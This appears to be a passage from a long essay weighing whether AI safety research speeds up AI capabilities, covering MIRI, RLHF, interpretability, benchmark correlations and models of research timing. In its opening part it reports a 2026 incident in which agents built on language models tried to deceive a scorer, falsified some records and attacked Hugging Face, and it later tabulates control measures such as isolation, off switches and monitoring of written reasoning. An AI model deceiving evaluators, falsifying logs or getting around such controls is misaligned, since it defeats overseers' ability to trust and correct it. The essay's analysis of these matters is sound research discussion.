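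Newton could test his laws on planets and falling objects long before anyone built a Moon rocket, but MIRI had no comparable way to test its work. Soares admitted that, for the time being, the case for its progress rested mostly on abstract arguments rather than demonstrations. He offered *logical induction*, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical claims, as only a clue to how an AI might reason about them.

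Soares suspected that an AGI built on principles similar to those of 2018 would be too opaque to align, so MIRI's new research looked for a transparent alternative to *gradient descent*, the method developers use to train neural networks by making many small changes to their weights. MIRI kept the technical details private. Like the developers of Linux, it wanted a form of system that people could check, but it had no way to make companies adopt one.

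A theory of goal-directed systems needs examples, and *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (Thane Ruthenis, 2023) argued that language models are the wrong ones. Ruthenis compared using them to predict AGI to studying gorilla brains to learn how to win a philosophy debate. The traditional fears about AGI concern systems that understand the world and plan to change it, as people do. Some researchers had found no sign of hidden planning in language models and concluded that these fears were mistaken. Ruthenis accepted their findings but concluded instead that language models were not on the way to AGI. He thought developers could make them a thousand times larger without endangering humanity, but that such models would never found new sciences on their own.

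Ruthenis was most worried about a developer who correctly decides that language models are safe and then changes their architecture to overcome some limitation. The new system is more capable because it can now plan in the way the safety argument had ruled out. But the developer still thinks of it as a language model with a small improvement, so doesn't check whether the argument still applies.

Christiano's argument for the safety of language-model agents failed in a similar way. But the events of July 2026 are difficult to reconcile with the claim that current AIs provide almost no relevant data. Agents built on language models pursued a goal for days, divided up the work and tried to deceive a scorer. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the records it evaluated, although OpenAI saw no case of the agents altering the logs that its own monitors read. Ruthenis could reply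 that reinforcement learning had turned these models into the kind of system he feared, but researchers would then still have relevant data before AGI arrives.

One commenter on Ruthenis's post suggested that language-model agents might be able to automate research while still needing to write out any complicated plan. He gave this about a 15 per cent chance, and another commenter thought it much more likely. Such agents couldn't scheme in secret as long as people could read and trust what they wrote. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their intentions openly in their reasoning, and this didn't protect anyone.

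Another critic objected that Ruthenis was also making a forecast, because he expected future AIs to have lasting goals and be able to plan for them in secret, and nobody had seen such an AI. Ruthenis answered that he was generalising from people, the only powerful general intelligences available. The critic replied that people also tend to care about others and not to destroy the world, so the same example could support a more reassuring forecast. Developers would need different restrictions depending on who was right. They would need tools that read the network's internal numbers if an AI plans secretly within its network, but they could inspect the program around the model if the AI's planning depends on that program.

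The agents in the July attack took goals from one another and sometimes got in each other's way, features that both accounts leave out. MIRI has done theoretical work on systems that have no clear boundary or whose parts have conflicting aims, so a general theory might eventually cover such a group. But researchers would still have to show that the theory described the particular system they faced, which would require knowing something about that system's form or mechanism.

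The table below lists the minimum people must know for various restrictions to work. Most entries include the system's capability level. This supports the view that people can restrict a system without predicting its whole design, though they may have to predict what it will be able to do. Several of the more precise restrictions also depend on the system's form.

| Restriction | The least that people must know | Kind of knowledge |
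|---|---|---|
| No outside connection | Every route out of the computer, and whether the system could persuade someone to open one | Engineering, capability level |
| Isolation with some connections left open | What the system could do with each connection, including when many copies cooperate | Engineering, capability level |
| Time limit or off switch | How quickly the system could do harm, copy itself or disable the switch | Capability level |
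| Threshold on training compute | How much compute the developer used, and how capable that usually makes a model | Broad technical form, capability level |
| Legal duties for highly capable models | What the system can do with the tools and reasoning time it will have | Capability level |
| Tests before release | Which abilities to test, and whether the system will change afterwards | Capability level, broad technical form |
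| Review of each command | That the system acts through separate commands, and which of them are harmful | Technical form |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | That the system must reason in words for harmful tasks, and that the words reveal its plans | Technical form, some mechanism |
| Proof that a program stays within bounds | The exact form of the program, which designers can choose in advance | Technical form |
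| Alignment based on a theory of goal-directed systems | That the system has the kind of goals and planning the theory describes | Mechanism |

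## The argument against discussing capability improvements

A person who correctly predicts the technical form of a future system has usually learned something a developer could use. In a 2024 forum post, Leake argued that people should keep nearly all ideas about AI, including the results of safety research, to private conversations between alignment researchers who trust each other. Her argument has four premises:

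1. Nearly every insight into AI helps people build it, whatever its author intended.
2. The people trying to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) outnumber the people trying to make it safe, and have much more money and equipment.
3. Making a superintelligence safe is harder than making one, and takes longer because more of the steps have to follow one another.
4. Safety researchers have to finish before the developers do, so an idea does good only if it helps safety more than it helps building.

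Suppose a paper saves safety researchers one month of work and developers two. Both groups have less work left, but the safety researchers have a month less to spare because the developers will finish two months sooner. If the first three premises are true, most papers about AI will have an effect like this, and researchers shouldn't publish them.

Leake also rejects the usual excuses for discussing capability improvements. Like Bostrom, she thinks that drawing attention to an idea already in print can do harm. If a ship has 85 per cent sailed, she writes, people shouldn't bring that up to 87. She also argues that anyone who warns that an idea is dangerous tells developers that it is powerful. She admits that safety researchers have no good system for sharing ideas privately. Until they do, she would rather they stayed silent or worked on something else.

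In the comments she was less strict. She said she mainly wanted people to weigh the effects of publishing, because many never do. She thought research on what goals to give an AI was usually better to publish than research on how to give it goals. One commenter doubted this, since some of her examples came from the theory of agents, which might help somebody build an agent. Another asked how far the rule would extend, and whether Charles Babbage and Alan Turing should have kept their work to themselves.

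### A calculation with one term missing

A commenter in another forum discussion gave a simpler reason for staying silent. They had specific ideas about what current AI lacks and which research would supply it. Sharing these ideas would bring AGI slightly closer if they were right and probably change nothing if they were wrong, so sharing them seemed to have only a downside.

This leaves out what a correct idea could do for safety. Let p be the probability that the idea is correct, c the harm it does by helping developers, and b the good it does by letting safety researchers prepare for the right system. If a wrong idea has no effect, the expected value of sharing is

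p(b − c).

The commenter's conclusion follows only if b is smaller than c. Once b is included, p affects how much is at stake but not whether sharing does good or harm. "I'm probably wrong, so I may as well publish" and "I'm probably wrong, so there's nothing to gain" are therefore mistaken for the same reason.

Wrong ideas may lead developers into a dead end, which Leake would welcome, or lead safety researchers to prepare for a system that nobody builds. Sharing them also gives critics a chance to correct them.

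The commenter was willing to reconsider if they came across safety work that depended on their ideas. This exception is sensible but hard to apply, because a safety researcher who needs an unpublished idea doesn't know it exists and can't ask for it.

### Does untangling a system also improve it?

Leake's first premise implies that c is rarely small, and Soares defended a similar view in a 2023 essay. He expects that anyone who could see in detail how a language model produces its answers would find a mess of coincidences and makeshift tricks. Researchers would have to untangle that mess to aim the system at a chosen goal. Untangling it would also make the system more capable, because the mess makes it wasteful and prone to error.

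For example, researchers might find two processes inside a model that answers medical questions. One retrieves facts, and the other predicts what the user would like to hear and sometimes overrides the first. Removing the second process would make the model more honest and its answers more accurate, so the finding would also be useful to a developer who cared only about accuracy.

Soares also guesses that the big capability gains would come first, because it is easier to notice that a system is hampering its own work than to tell what it is aiming at. Alignment research would then always be catching up. He would prefer to stop developing more capable AI, rather than continue in private, and look for another route, such as running copies of human minds on computers. He adds that if development did continue under regulation, officials could judge safety claims only if several teams had competing,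 well-tested theories of how AI systems think. Those teams would have to show their theories to each other and to the officials, which requires more openness than Leake's rule allows.

In MIRI's 2018 account of its research, Nate Soares had been less sure that alignment research would help developers. He compared two kinds of mathematical discovery. One was *interval arithmetic*, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. Suppose a room is 2.9 to 3.1 metres wide and 3.9 to 4.1 metres long. Ordinary arithmetic multiplies 3 by 4 to get 12 square metres. Interval arithmetic multiplies the lower bounds together, then the upper bounds, to get an area between 11.31 and 12.71 square metres. This takes twice as many multiplications, so nobody would use it to speed up a program, but it guarantees that the error is no larger than the user assumed. MIRI would want to spread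 an alignment result of this kind as widely as possible.

His other example was probability theory. Knowing it isn't enough to write a program that recognises cats in photographs, and an engineer can write one without thinking much about probability. But researchers relied on probability theory to invent machine learning, and they still use it to think about their methods. The seventeenth-century mathematicians who studied games of chance could not have foreseen this. MIRI couldn't tell which of the two examples its own results would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out what an insight would lead to.

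Soares relied on analogies and general reasoning in both 2018 and 2023. Some results from safety research have since had time to affect how developers build AI.

### Training on human ratings

The most disputed case is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the model to give answers that this network scores highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a basic solution that researchers needed working before they could study harder alignment problems. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

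When Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, a model from 2020, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was easy for ordinary people to use and that the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that training on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect.

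Two comparisons bear on this question, but neither isolates the effect of RLHF. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3.5 on answers that reviewers rated highly, and the next version by reinforcement learning. Christiano considered the second only modestly better, though OpenAI may also have changed other things. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for its aggressive replies. The critic concluded from Sydney's behavior that developers had no adequate substitute for RLHF, but this conclusion depends on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without it.

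Christiano accepted that his work had sped up AI, though by days rather than months. The two men disagreed mainly about its commercial effects. RLHF made it easier for customers to use abilities that the model largely had already, and one of Leake's critics noted that RLHF can even weaken some abilities, such as playing chess. Soares described a different process, in which understanding a system reveals how to make it more capable. But a safety method that makes AI do what customers want will attract investment, and developers can spend the money on more capable systems. Leake's first premise is therefore strongest for safety research that improves a product, and weaker for research with no obvious customers, such as a study of whether agents resist being switched off.

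### A design inspired by interpretability

Soares expected *interpretability* research, which studies the mechanisms inside neural networks, to help developers before it helped alignment. Such research has influenced at least one new design. Researchers at Anthropic had described *induction heads*, parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will follow it again. If a story has already mentioned Mrs Dalloway, induction heads help the model write "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs".

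In December 2022, the designers of the H3 architecture cited this work as an inspiration. H3 replaces most of a model's *attention*, the operation that compares each word with all the earlier ones. The computing that attention needs grows with n², where n is the length of the text, so doubling the length quadruples it. H3's computing grows with n log n, so doubling the length slightly more than doubles it. The designers of Hyena, which builds on H3, cited the same research.

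Commenters on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a forum post about H3, disagreed about how much this mattered. One knew of other designers who had credited interpretability research, but of no such design that had contributed to the leading models. The commenter considered this weak evidence of safety, because very few new ideas of any kind survive in leading models and a single success could have a large effect. A commenter on another post, *A rocket interpretability analogy*, wrote that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that others would not have made. They also warned against treating the paper that introduces a technique as good evidence that the technique works.

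The claim that these designs lead nowhere has become harder to defend since 2023. Mamba, a later architecture, builds partly on H3, and AI21 Labs and NVIDIA have both released models that combine Mamba with attention. These models were not the most capable of their time, and nobody has shown how much Mamba owes to induction heads, but H3 has had more influence than the commenters knew.

One commenter thought interpretability had done even less for alignment than for capabilities. The commenter argued that researchers who try to understand networks in general will find whatever is easiest to find, and that more of those findings will help developers than will help alignment. They advised researchers to study something narrower, such as how a model represents values. Another commenter replied that narrow research may solve the problem it targets, but that broad research is more likely to help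 with problems nobody knew about. This objection matters for anyone preparing for a future system, because some of that system's problems will be new.

### What benchmark scores can show

Test scores offer a different kind of evidence about whether safety and capability go together. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability into one capability score for each model. They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each of many safety tests. The correlation between two rankings is 100 per cent if they are identical and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other.

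| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat a model's safeguards | −31.4% |
| Avoiding ethical violations in text-based games | −53.0% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
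| Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests largely tracked capability. Ren and colleagues warn that a company can exploit this by training a larger model and advertising its higher scores as progress in safety. Their correlations show that more capable models do better on some safety tests, whereas Leake's premise is that safety research makes models more capable. The correlations bear on that premise only indirectly. If a safety score rises whenever models get more capable, research that raises the score may simply be capabilities research. If the score falls, developers won't fix the problem just by building larger models, so research on it is less likely to be capabilities research.

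Ren and colleagues also found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which tests would track capability. Two measures of *calibration*, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, illustrate this. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time and always reports 90 per cent confidence, and another is right 60 per cent of the time and always reports 60 per cent. Both are perfectly calibrated, and a measure called root mean square calibration error gives each a score of zero. The Brier score, where lower is better, averages the squared difference between the reported confidence and what happened:

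0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

The first model does better on the Brier score only because it is more accurate. The Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy across the language models, compared with 20.1 per cent for the other measure. A researcher could easily choose the wrong measure and believe they were working purely on safety.

Newer studies mostly find a weak relationship between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily agents turn to dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test concerning human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on average safety. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that safety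 training reduced agents' vulnerability by more than their growing capability would predict.

Such correlations are fragile, though. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined a test in which models judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Among 20 models, general knowledge correlated at 0.71 with overall accuracy, but at only 0.16 with recognising harmless records as harmless. The second figure had been 0.85 for the first nine models they tried. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 tests and found that capability tests with the same label rank models consistently, while safety tests with the same label don't. Two studies of "safety" may therefore be measuring quite different things.

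These results count against the broadest form of Leake's first premise, since some kinds of safety don't come with capability and need separate work. Tracing an idea from a safety paper into a more capable model would be a much more direct test, but none of these studies did that.

### More builders than useful ideas

Few people dispute Leake's second premise, that developers greatly outnumber safety researchers, but one commenter used it to argue against her. If there are ten equally able developers for every safety researcher, then even if all the safety researchers switched to building AI, they would add at most a tenth to the effort. The by-products of their safety work should add much less. That contribution would be small compared with the loss if staying silent about capability improvements halved the speed of safety research.

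This reply assumes that safety research isn't unusually valuable to developers. Another commenter cited RLHF as a counterexample, which returns the dispute to the first premise. Leake is worried about how many developers could use each idea, while her critic argues that only a small share of developers' ideas comes from safety researchers. Both may be right, in which case the danger comes from the occasional idea that developers would not have had without help.

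Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, thinks such ideas are very rare. He argues that Leake underestimates how hard it is to find an idea that helps capabilities much, and how hard it is to persuade anyone to use it. Developers already have more ideas than they can try but don't know which ones work, and they ignore most of them unless somebody provides strong experimental evidence. A commenter who agreed with Gao added that machine learning has produced many clever ideas that turned out to be useless, and many successful methods whose inventors misunderstood why they worked. Someone who is too worried to test an idea may also keep believing it is far more powerful than it is.

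If Gao is right, an untested prediction about AGI's technical form is much less dangerous than an experiment showing that a particular design works. Anyone running such an experiment would almost certainly notice that they were doing capabilities research. Gao's argument would be weaker if testing took so few resources that developers ran out of promising ideas to test.

The third premise, that safety takes longer, has support from people who reject Leake's conclusion. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that AI as a whole is further ahead than interpretability and advancing very quickly, and he wants to speed up interpretability research in response. But even if alignment is harder than building AI, a new insight doesn't necessarily help alignment less. As a commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* pointed out, a task may be easy because there are many ways to do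 it, in which case one more adds little. If a task is so hard that nobody has found a way to do it, one workable approach could help a great deal.

Leake has a further reason to think publishing favours developers. She suspects alignment researchers tend to reason better than developers, so they need other people's ideas less. One of her critics thinks they need them more. A developer can change a network and see at once whether it makes fewer errors. A researcher with a theory of how AI systems might deceive people often has no such test, and so depends more on other researchers to point out mistakes.

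The fourth premise compares what an idea does for each side, so it matters whether developers would have found the idea anyway. One commenter advised people to assume that any obvious idea is already being tried or doesn't work, but this is too strong, because somebody has to try each idea first. The critic of RLHF observed that, before ChatGPT, no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up RLHF, apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which many former OpenAI staff had joined. The basic method had been published in 2017. Christiano believes that others would have adopted RLHF eventually, but he doesn't think this made his work neutral. He argued that doing something sooner matters, and that most work in science and engineering has its main effect this way. He agrees with Leake on this, though he thinks the benefits of having RLHF earlier outweighed the harms.

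After decades of argument about disclosure, many computer security researchers now report a software flaw to the company responsible before publishing it. This works when the company can repair the flaw before many attackers exploit it. A supporter of Leake's view thought AI was more like research that makes viruses more dangerous, because nobody yet knows how to produce a defence quickly. The supporter would worry less about publication once defenders could reliably respond in time.

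### The graphite measurements of 1940

Physicists who studied nuclear fission faced a similar choice, and one result they kept secret may have mattered a great deal. To run a reactor on natural uranium, they needed a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was an obvious candidate in both the United States and Germany. In 1940 Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and their colleagues at Columbia University found that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to be promising. Szilard wanted to keep the measurement secret. Fermi objected at first but gave way, and they didn't publish it.

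Walther Bothe also measured graphite, in Heidelberg, and by early 1941 he had concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The usual explanation is that his graphite was impure. A boron atom absorbs roughly 200,000 times as many slow neutrons as a carbon atom, so one boron atom among a million carbon atoms increases the absorption by about a fifth. The Germans chose heavy water as their moderator, and Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked the Norwegian plant that supplied it. Germany never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, whereas Fermi's graphite reactor in Chicago did.

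According to a popular account, Szilard's secrecy crippled the German project, because the American figure would have shown Bothe his mistake. Historians such as Mark Walker doubt that the error was so decisive. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, recognised that impurities could explain the result. In Walker's account, army officials knew that purer graphite might work but thought it would cost too much to make, while heavy water seemed obtainable. Germany also committed far less money and labour to its project than the United States did.

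Even if the popular account is right, it supports a narrower rule than Leake's. Both sides had the idea of using graphite, but Szilard withheld a reliable measurement showing that it would work, which is the kind of knowledge Gao considers scarce.

Szilard's other efforts show how easily secrecy can fail. In 1939 he asked physicists abroad to stop publishing on chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. That April the group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and within days German physicists were writing to their government about nuclear energy. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and urged Stalin to start a Soviet project.

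The comparison with AI is poor in other ways. Only a few laboratories could do this work in 1940, so one mistaken measurement could mislead a whole country, but many more AI developers can now repeat an experiment that failed elsewhere. Szilard wanted his side to build the bomb first, and his side used the graphite result to do so. Leake wants to keep ideas from everyone trying to build superintelligence, including companies in her allies' countries. The physicists at Columbia could also discuss their secret and correct each other's mistakes, while many safety researchers who followed Leake's advice would have nobody to tell.

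## Weighing better safeguards against faster progress

By Leake's reasoning, a paper that saves safety researchers one month of work and saves developers two leaves the safety researchers a month worse off. This assumes that a month is worth the same whenever it comes, and that developers keep both months they gain. Christiano disputed both assumptions in 2023. He thought that a month shortly before dangerous AI arrives is worth more than a month long before, and that some kinds of early progress make later progress slower. If he was right, an insight that speeds up development could still leave safety researchers better off.

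### Who learns from a measurement

Christiano wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* at the request of the team that later became METR. He wanted the team, which was testing what language-model agents could do, to publish more. He defended sharing its test tasks, its results, and descriptions of what agents did well and badly. He also accepted that publishing results might reveal small improvements in agent design when these were hard to separate from the results. He did not defend publishing every idea for making AI more capable, and one reader concluded from the post that new techniques for training the underlying models should stay private.

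He argued that outsiders learn the most from such measurements. People who work with language models every day already know roughly what the models can do, while an official deciding whether to regulate them may have little idea. The people pushing hardest for faster progress are also the least likely to change their plans because of a test result. They were already short of chips, money and trained staff, so wider enthusiasm would speed them up only a little.

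Developers, like outsiders, sometimes underestimate AI systems. A developer decides how well to guard a model against theft by estimating what a thief could do with it. Even a careful developer may wrongly believe that a model can't tell a test from real use, or can't get around its controls, and so choose precautions that fail. The attack on Hugging Face fits this description, though published measurements might not have prevented it, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved.

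Christiano thought a realistic improvement in people's understanding of AI could cut the risk by tens of per cent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing this kind of information were 5 to 10 times the harm from faster progress. For example, if sharing cut the risk by 20 per cent, the acceleration would add back only 2 to 4 per cent. He had no data for either figure, and if he overstated the benefits tenfold, the harm would equal or exceed them. He was also less concerned about speeding up language-model agents because he expected them to be unusually safe, and his prediction about reward hacking has since failed. But he meant the estimate of 5 to 10 to hold even without that expectation of safety.

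### A day now for half a day later

Christiano thought acceleration did so little harm partly because of the risk of an *overhang*, which means unused room for quick progress that later investment could exploit suddenly. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they were spending only millions on turning those models into agents, many cheap improvements to agents would remain. Once agents became profitable, companies would rush to make them. Making a few of these improvements early would speed up AI at the time but leave fewer for the rush. Christiano guessed that speeding up progress by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later.

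Let c be the fraction of a day that comes back, and let v be the value of a later day compared with a day now. Speeding up progress by one day costs one present day and returns c later days, so its net value, in present days, is

cv − 1.

Christiano guessed that c was 0.5 and v was 2, which gives 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. He was sympathetic to values of c from 0 to 0.9 and thought v might be much higher than 2 in many cases. For work on policy, he believed one day in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected several more doublings.

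| Fraction of a day returned (c) | Later day worth the same (v = 1) | Worth twice as much (v = 2) | Worth four times as much (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

With v = 2, his range for c gives results from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. The calculation can't show whether speeding up agents was good or bad in 2023, and Christiano said he was ambivalent about it.

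It does change the result for the paper that saves safety researchers one month and developers two. If the safety researchers' month is worth one present month, the net value is 1 + 2(cv − 1). If no time is returned, this is −1, which is Leake's answer. On Christiano's central guesses it is +1, because the acceleration does no net harm and the safety benefit remains. The net value is zero when cv is 0.5, for example if a quarter of the time is returned and later time is worth twice as much.

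The value of c depends heavily on the kind of progress. Christiano pointed out in a footnote that speeding up everything by one day must bring the end exactly one day closer, so c averages zero over all kinds of progress. He expected c to be positive in neglected areas and negative in areas that already receive heavy investment, such as computer chips. If c is −0.2 and v is 2, each day of acceleration loses the equivalent of 1.4 present days. Agents may have been neglected in 2023, but they are now a main product of the leading companies. By Christiano's reasoning, c for work on agents has probably fallen since he wrote.

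Christiano didn't recommend speeding up AI to make it safer. He thought the risk would have been lower if people had built GPT-4 in 2012, at great expense and on worse computers, because further growth would have been harder to achieve and easier to regulate. By 2023 he expected further acceleration to do harm on balance, though less than it seemed. The forum post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues for a stricter standard, requiring much stronger evidence than usual before anyone deliberately speeds up AGI. That seems reasonable when the guesses of the plan's own advocate range from net benefit to net harm. But Christiano was mostly asking whether the team should keep its measurements private, and he denied that silence was a safe default, since keeping the public ignorant could also end in catastrophe.

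### Ten years or six

A commenter on Sotala's *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more* made a similar calculation. Sotala had argued that early capabilities research gives safety researchers longer to study the kind of system they will have to align. To test this, the commenter compared two scenarios with made-up numbers. In the first, safety researchers have ten years before AGI, but the technology behind it is visible only in the last two. In the second, they have six years, and the technology is visible throughout.

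Let a year without the technology be worth 1 and a year with it be worth w. The ten years are then worth 8 + 2w and the six years 6w. The six years are better if

6w > 8 + 2w,

which means that w must be greater than 2. If a year with the technology is worth three times as much as one without it, the six years are worth 18 and the ten years 14. If it is worth one and a half times as much, they are worth 9 and 11.

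The commenter's example has the same break-even point as Christiano's guesses because both use the same value of c. Moving from the ten-year case to the six-year case removes eight years without the technology and adds four years with it, so half the lost time is regained.

The comparison assumes that safety researchers know when they have the decisive technology. They would waste much of the six years if they didn't recognise it, or if they were studying something else that looked more promising. Herd would probably say that researchers have been able to study the core of this technology since the first large language models. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI, so in his view they may still be in the eight years without it. Researchers therefore also have to predict the technical form of future AI to know which years are the valuable ones.

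### Does early work make later work slower?

In the same thread, Byrnes objected that Sotala's argument works only if more capabilities research now makes the development of AGI more gradual. If it just makes the whole process happen some years earlier, he argued, the effect is the same as putting every safety researcher to sleep for that long. If they had stayed awake, they could have done some useful work in those years and then carried on as before. Byrnes agreed that some important safety work has to wait until AGI is closer, but denied that this makes the earlier years worthless.

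In Christiano's terms, Byrnes thinks c is close to zero. Early research can slow later research only if something other than research holds progress back. Byrnes considered faster hardware, but he guessed that existing chips could already run a superhuman AGI with the right algorithms. He also considered neuroscience, but if it helps people invent those algorithms, it is itself capabilities research. Otherwise he could think only of minor obstacles, such as the software that prepares programs to run on graphics chips, which might delay developers by a few months today and a few weeks in a decade.

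He also valued early safety work because some of it could help people choose which kind of AGI to build, and such guidance is useless once developers have built the wrong kind.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes has since argued that the brain-like AI he envisions might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent. A team of 60 could do 30 person-years in six months. He contrasts this with the forecast *AI 2027*, in which people and machines put millions of person-years into crossing the same gap. If he is right, safety researchers would have almost no time to work with the decisive technology before it became superintelligent, however early anyone started developing it.

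Another commenter suggested that governments could make the last stage more gradual even if technology didn't. Suppose 95 per cent of progress on alignment happens between a system that is almost AGI and AGI itself. If safety work is well funded, companies can reassure everyone by pointing to their tests, and this interval lasts two years. If safety work has lagged behind, failures alarm politicians, who pass rules that extend the interval to eight years. Researchers would then have four times as long for the work that matters most. The argument depends on the failures being alarming but survivable, and on governments responding by delaying AGI for years.

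### Recent models of research timing

Two models from 2026 treat the value of later time more carefully. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. He takes most of his figures from a worked example by the nonprofit AI Futures Project. In the model, if development continues at full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

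In Gan's model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. An extra month is worth the danger its research removes, minus the danger of keeping the current model running for another month. Gan measures danger by *cumulative hazard*, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 per cent chance corresponds to an H of 1.386. At the start of the period, a month of ordinary safety research removes a little over 8 per cent of the danger ahead and the current model adds only 0.00235, so an extra month is worth

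0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 ≈ 0.117.

This would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 per cent. Later on, the current model is more dangerous, and less future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. The value of an extra month therefore falls and turns negative just before month 16. Christiano assumed the opposite, though Gan covers only the last year and a half and Christiano was comparing 2023 with that period.

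Gan then allows for two effects that favour waiting. Stronger models could make safety research more productive, and what researchers learn from early models might not apply to later ones. He calculates the best time to begin a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves its effort from capabilities research to safety research.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge that survives to the end | Best month to begin the pause | Fall in risk if it begins at once | Fall in risk if it begins in the best month |
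|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times the start | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times the start | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both effects are present, and even then by about three percentage points. Higher productivity alone isn't enough, because knowledge gained early protects people for longer. Gan says his figures are judgements rather than estimates, so the pattern of results is more informative than their sizes.

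How much early knowledge stays useful depends largely on how much AI systems change technically. Methods for monitoring chains of thought, for example, became less useful when GPT-6 Astra began writing down less of its reasoning. A researcher who correctly predicts such a change can choose work that will still apply afterward, which makes her early months of research more valuable.

Gan's assumptions also allow a rough calculation of c, though he doesn't make it himself. He assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so growing compute alone doubles the speed of research every year. If an insight saves developers a day when the end is a year away, they reach each later stage with slightly less compute than they would otherwise have had. By the end they are only half a day ahead. With n months left,

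c = 1 − 2^(−n/12).

| Months left when the insight arrives | Fraction of a day returned (c) | Value of a later day needed to break even (v = 1/c) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 18 |

Christiano's guess of 0.5 is therefore plausible if compute limits research and keeps growing whatever the researchers do. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), describes the same effect for a laboratory that slows down. If every stage took about 1.4 times as long, the laboratory would finish 7.5 months late with constant compute, but about four months late with compute growing as above. Byrnes would reject this calculation because he thinks developers already have all the hardware they need, which would make c zero again.

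In Gan's simplest case, acceleration isn't worthwhile even if c is 0.65. Later months are worth less than early ones in this case, so v is below 1 and the net value is below 0.65 − 1 = −0.35.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches a different conclusion about time late in development. He expects a "safety windfall" when researchers can first study a complete AGI before its release. Until then, they have to work with weaker systems and don't know its exact design. He assumes that safety research will advance very quickly for some weeks or months, then slow as the easy problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years. In one, AGI would normally take five years, and the best release date is after only 1.3 years.

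Bostrom favours speed partly for reasons unrelated to safety research. He counts only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die each day, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence could raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Immediate release would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. Someone who also counts future generations could accept a far longer delay. Bostrom's plan also requires someone to be able to pause at the end of development, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He assumes, without demonstrating it, that safety research would advance much faster once there was an advanced system to study, so his model is not evidence that time for this research is more useful late in development.

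In both models, the value of extra time depends on how fast safety research progresses. In Gan's companion paper on competition between laboratories, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an extra month does only harm if researchers learn nothing in it, because people are exposed to a dangerous system for longer. Bostrom finds that very fast safety progress also favours an early release, since the risk soon falls far enough. The longest delays make sense when progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for.

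### What has changed since 2023

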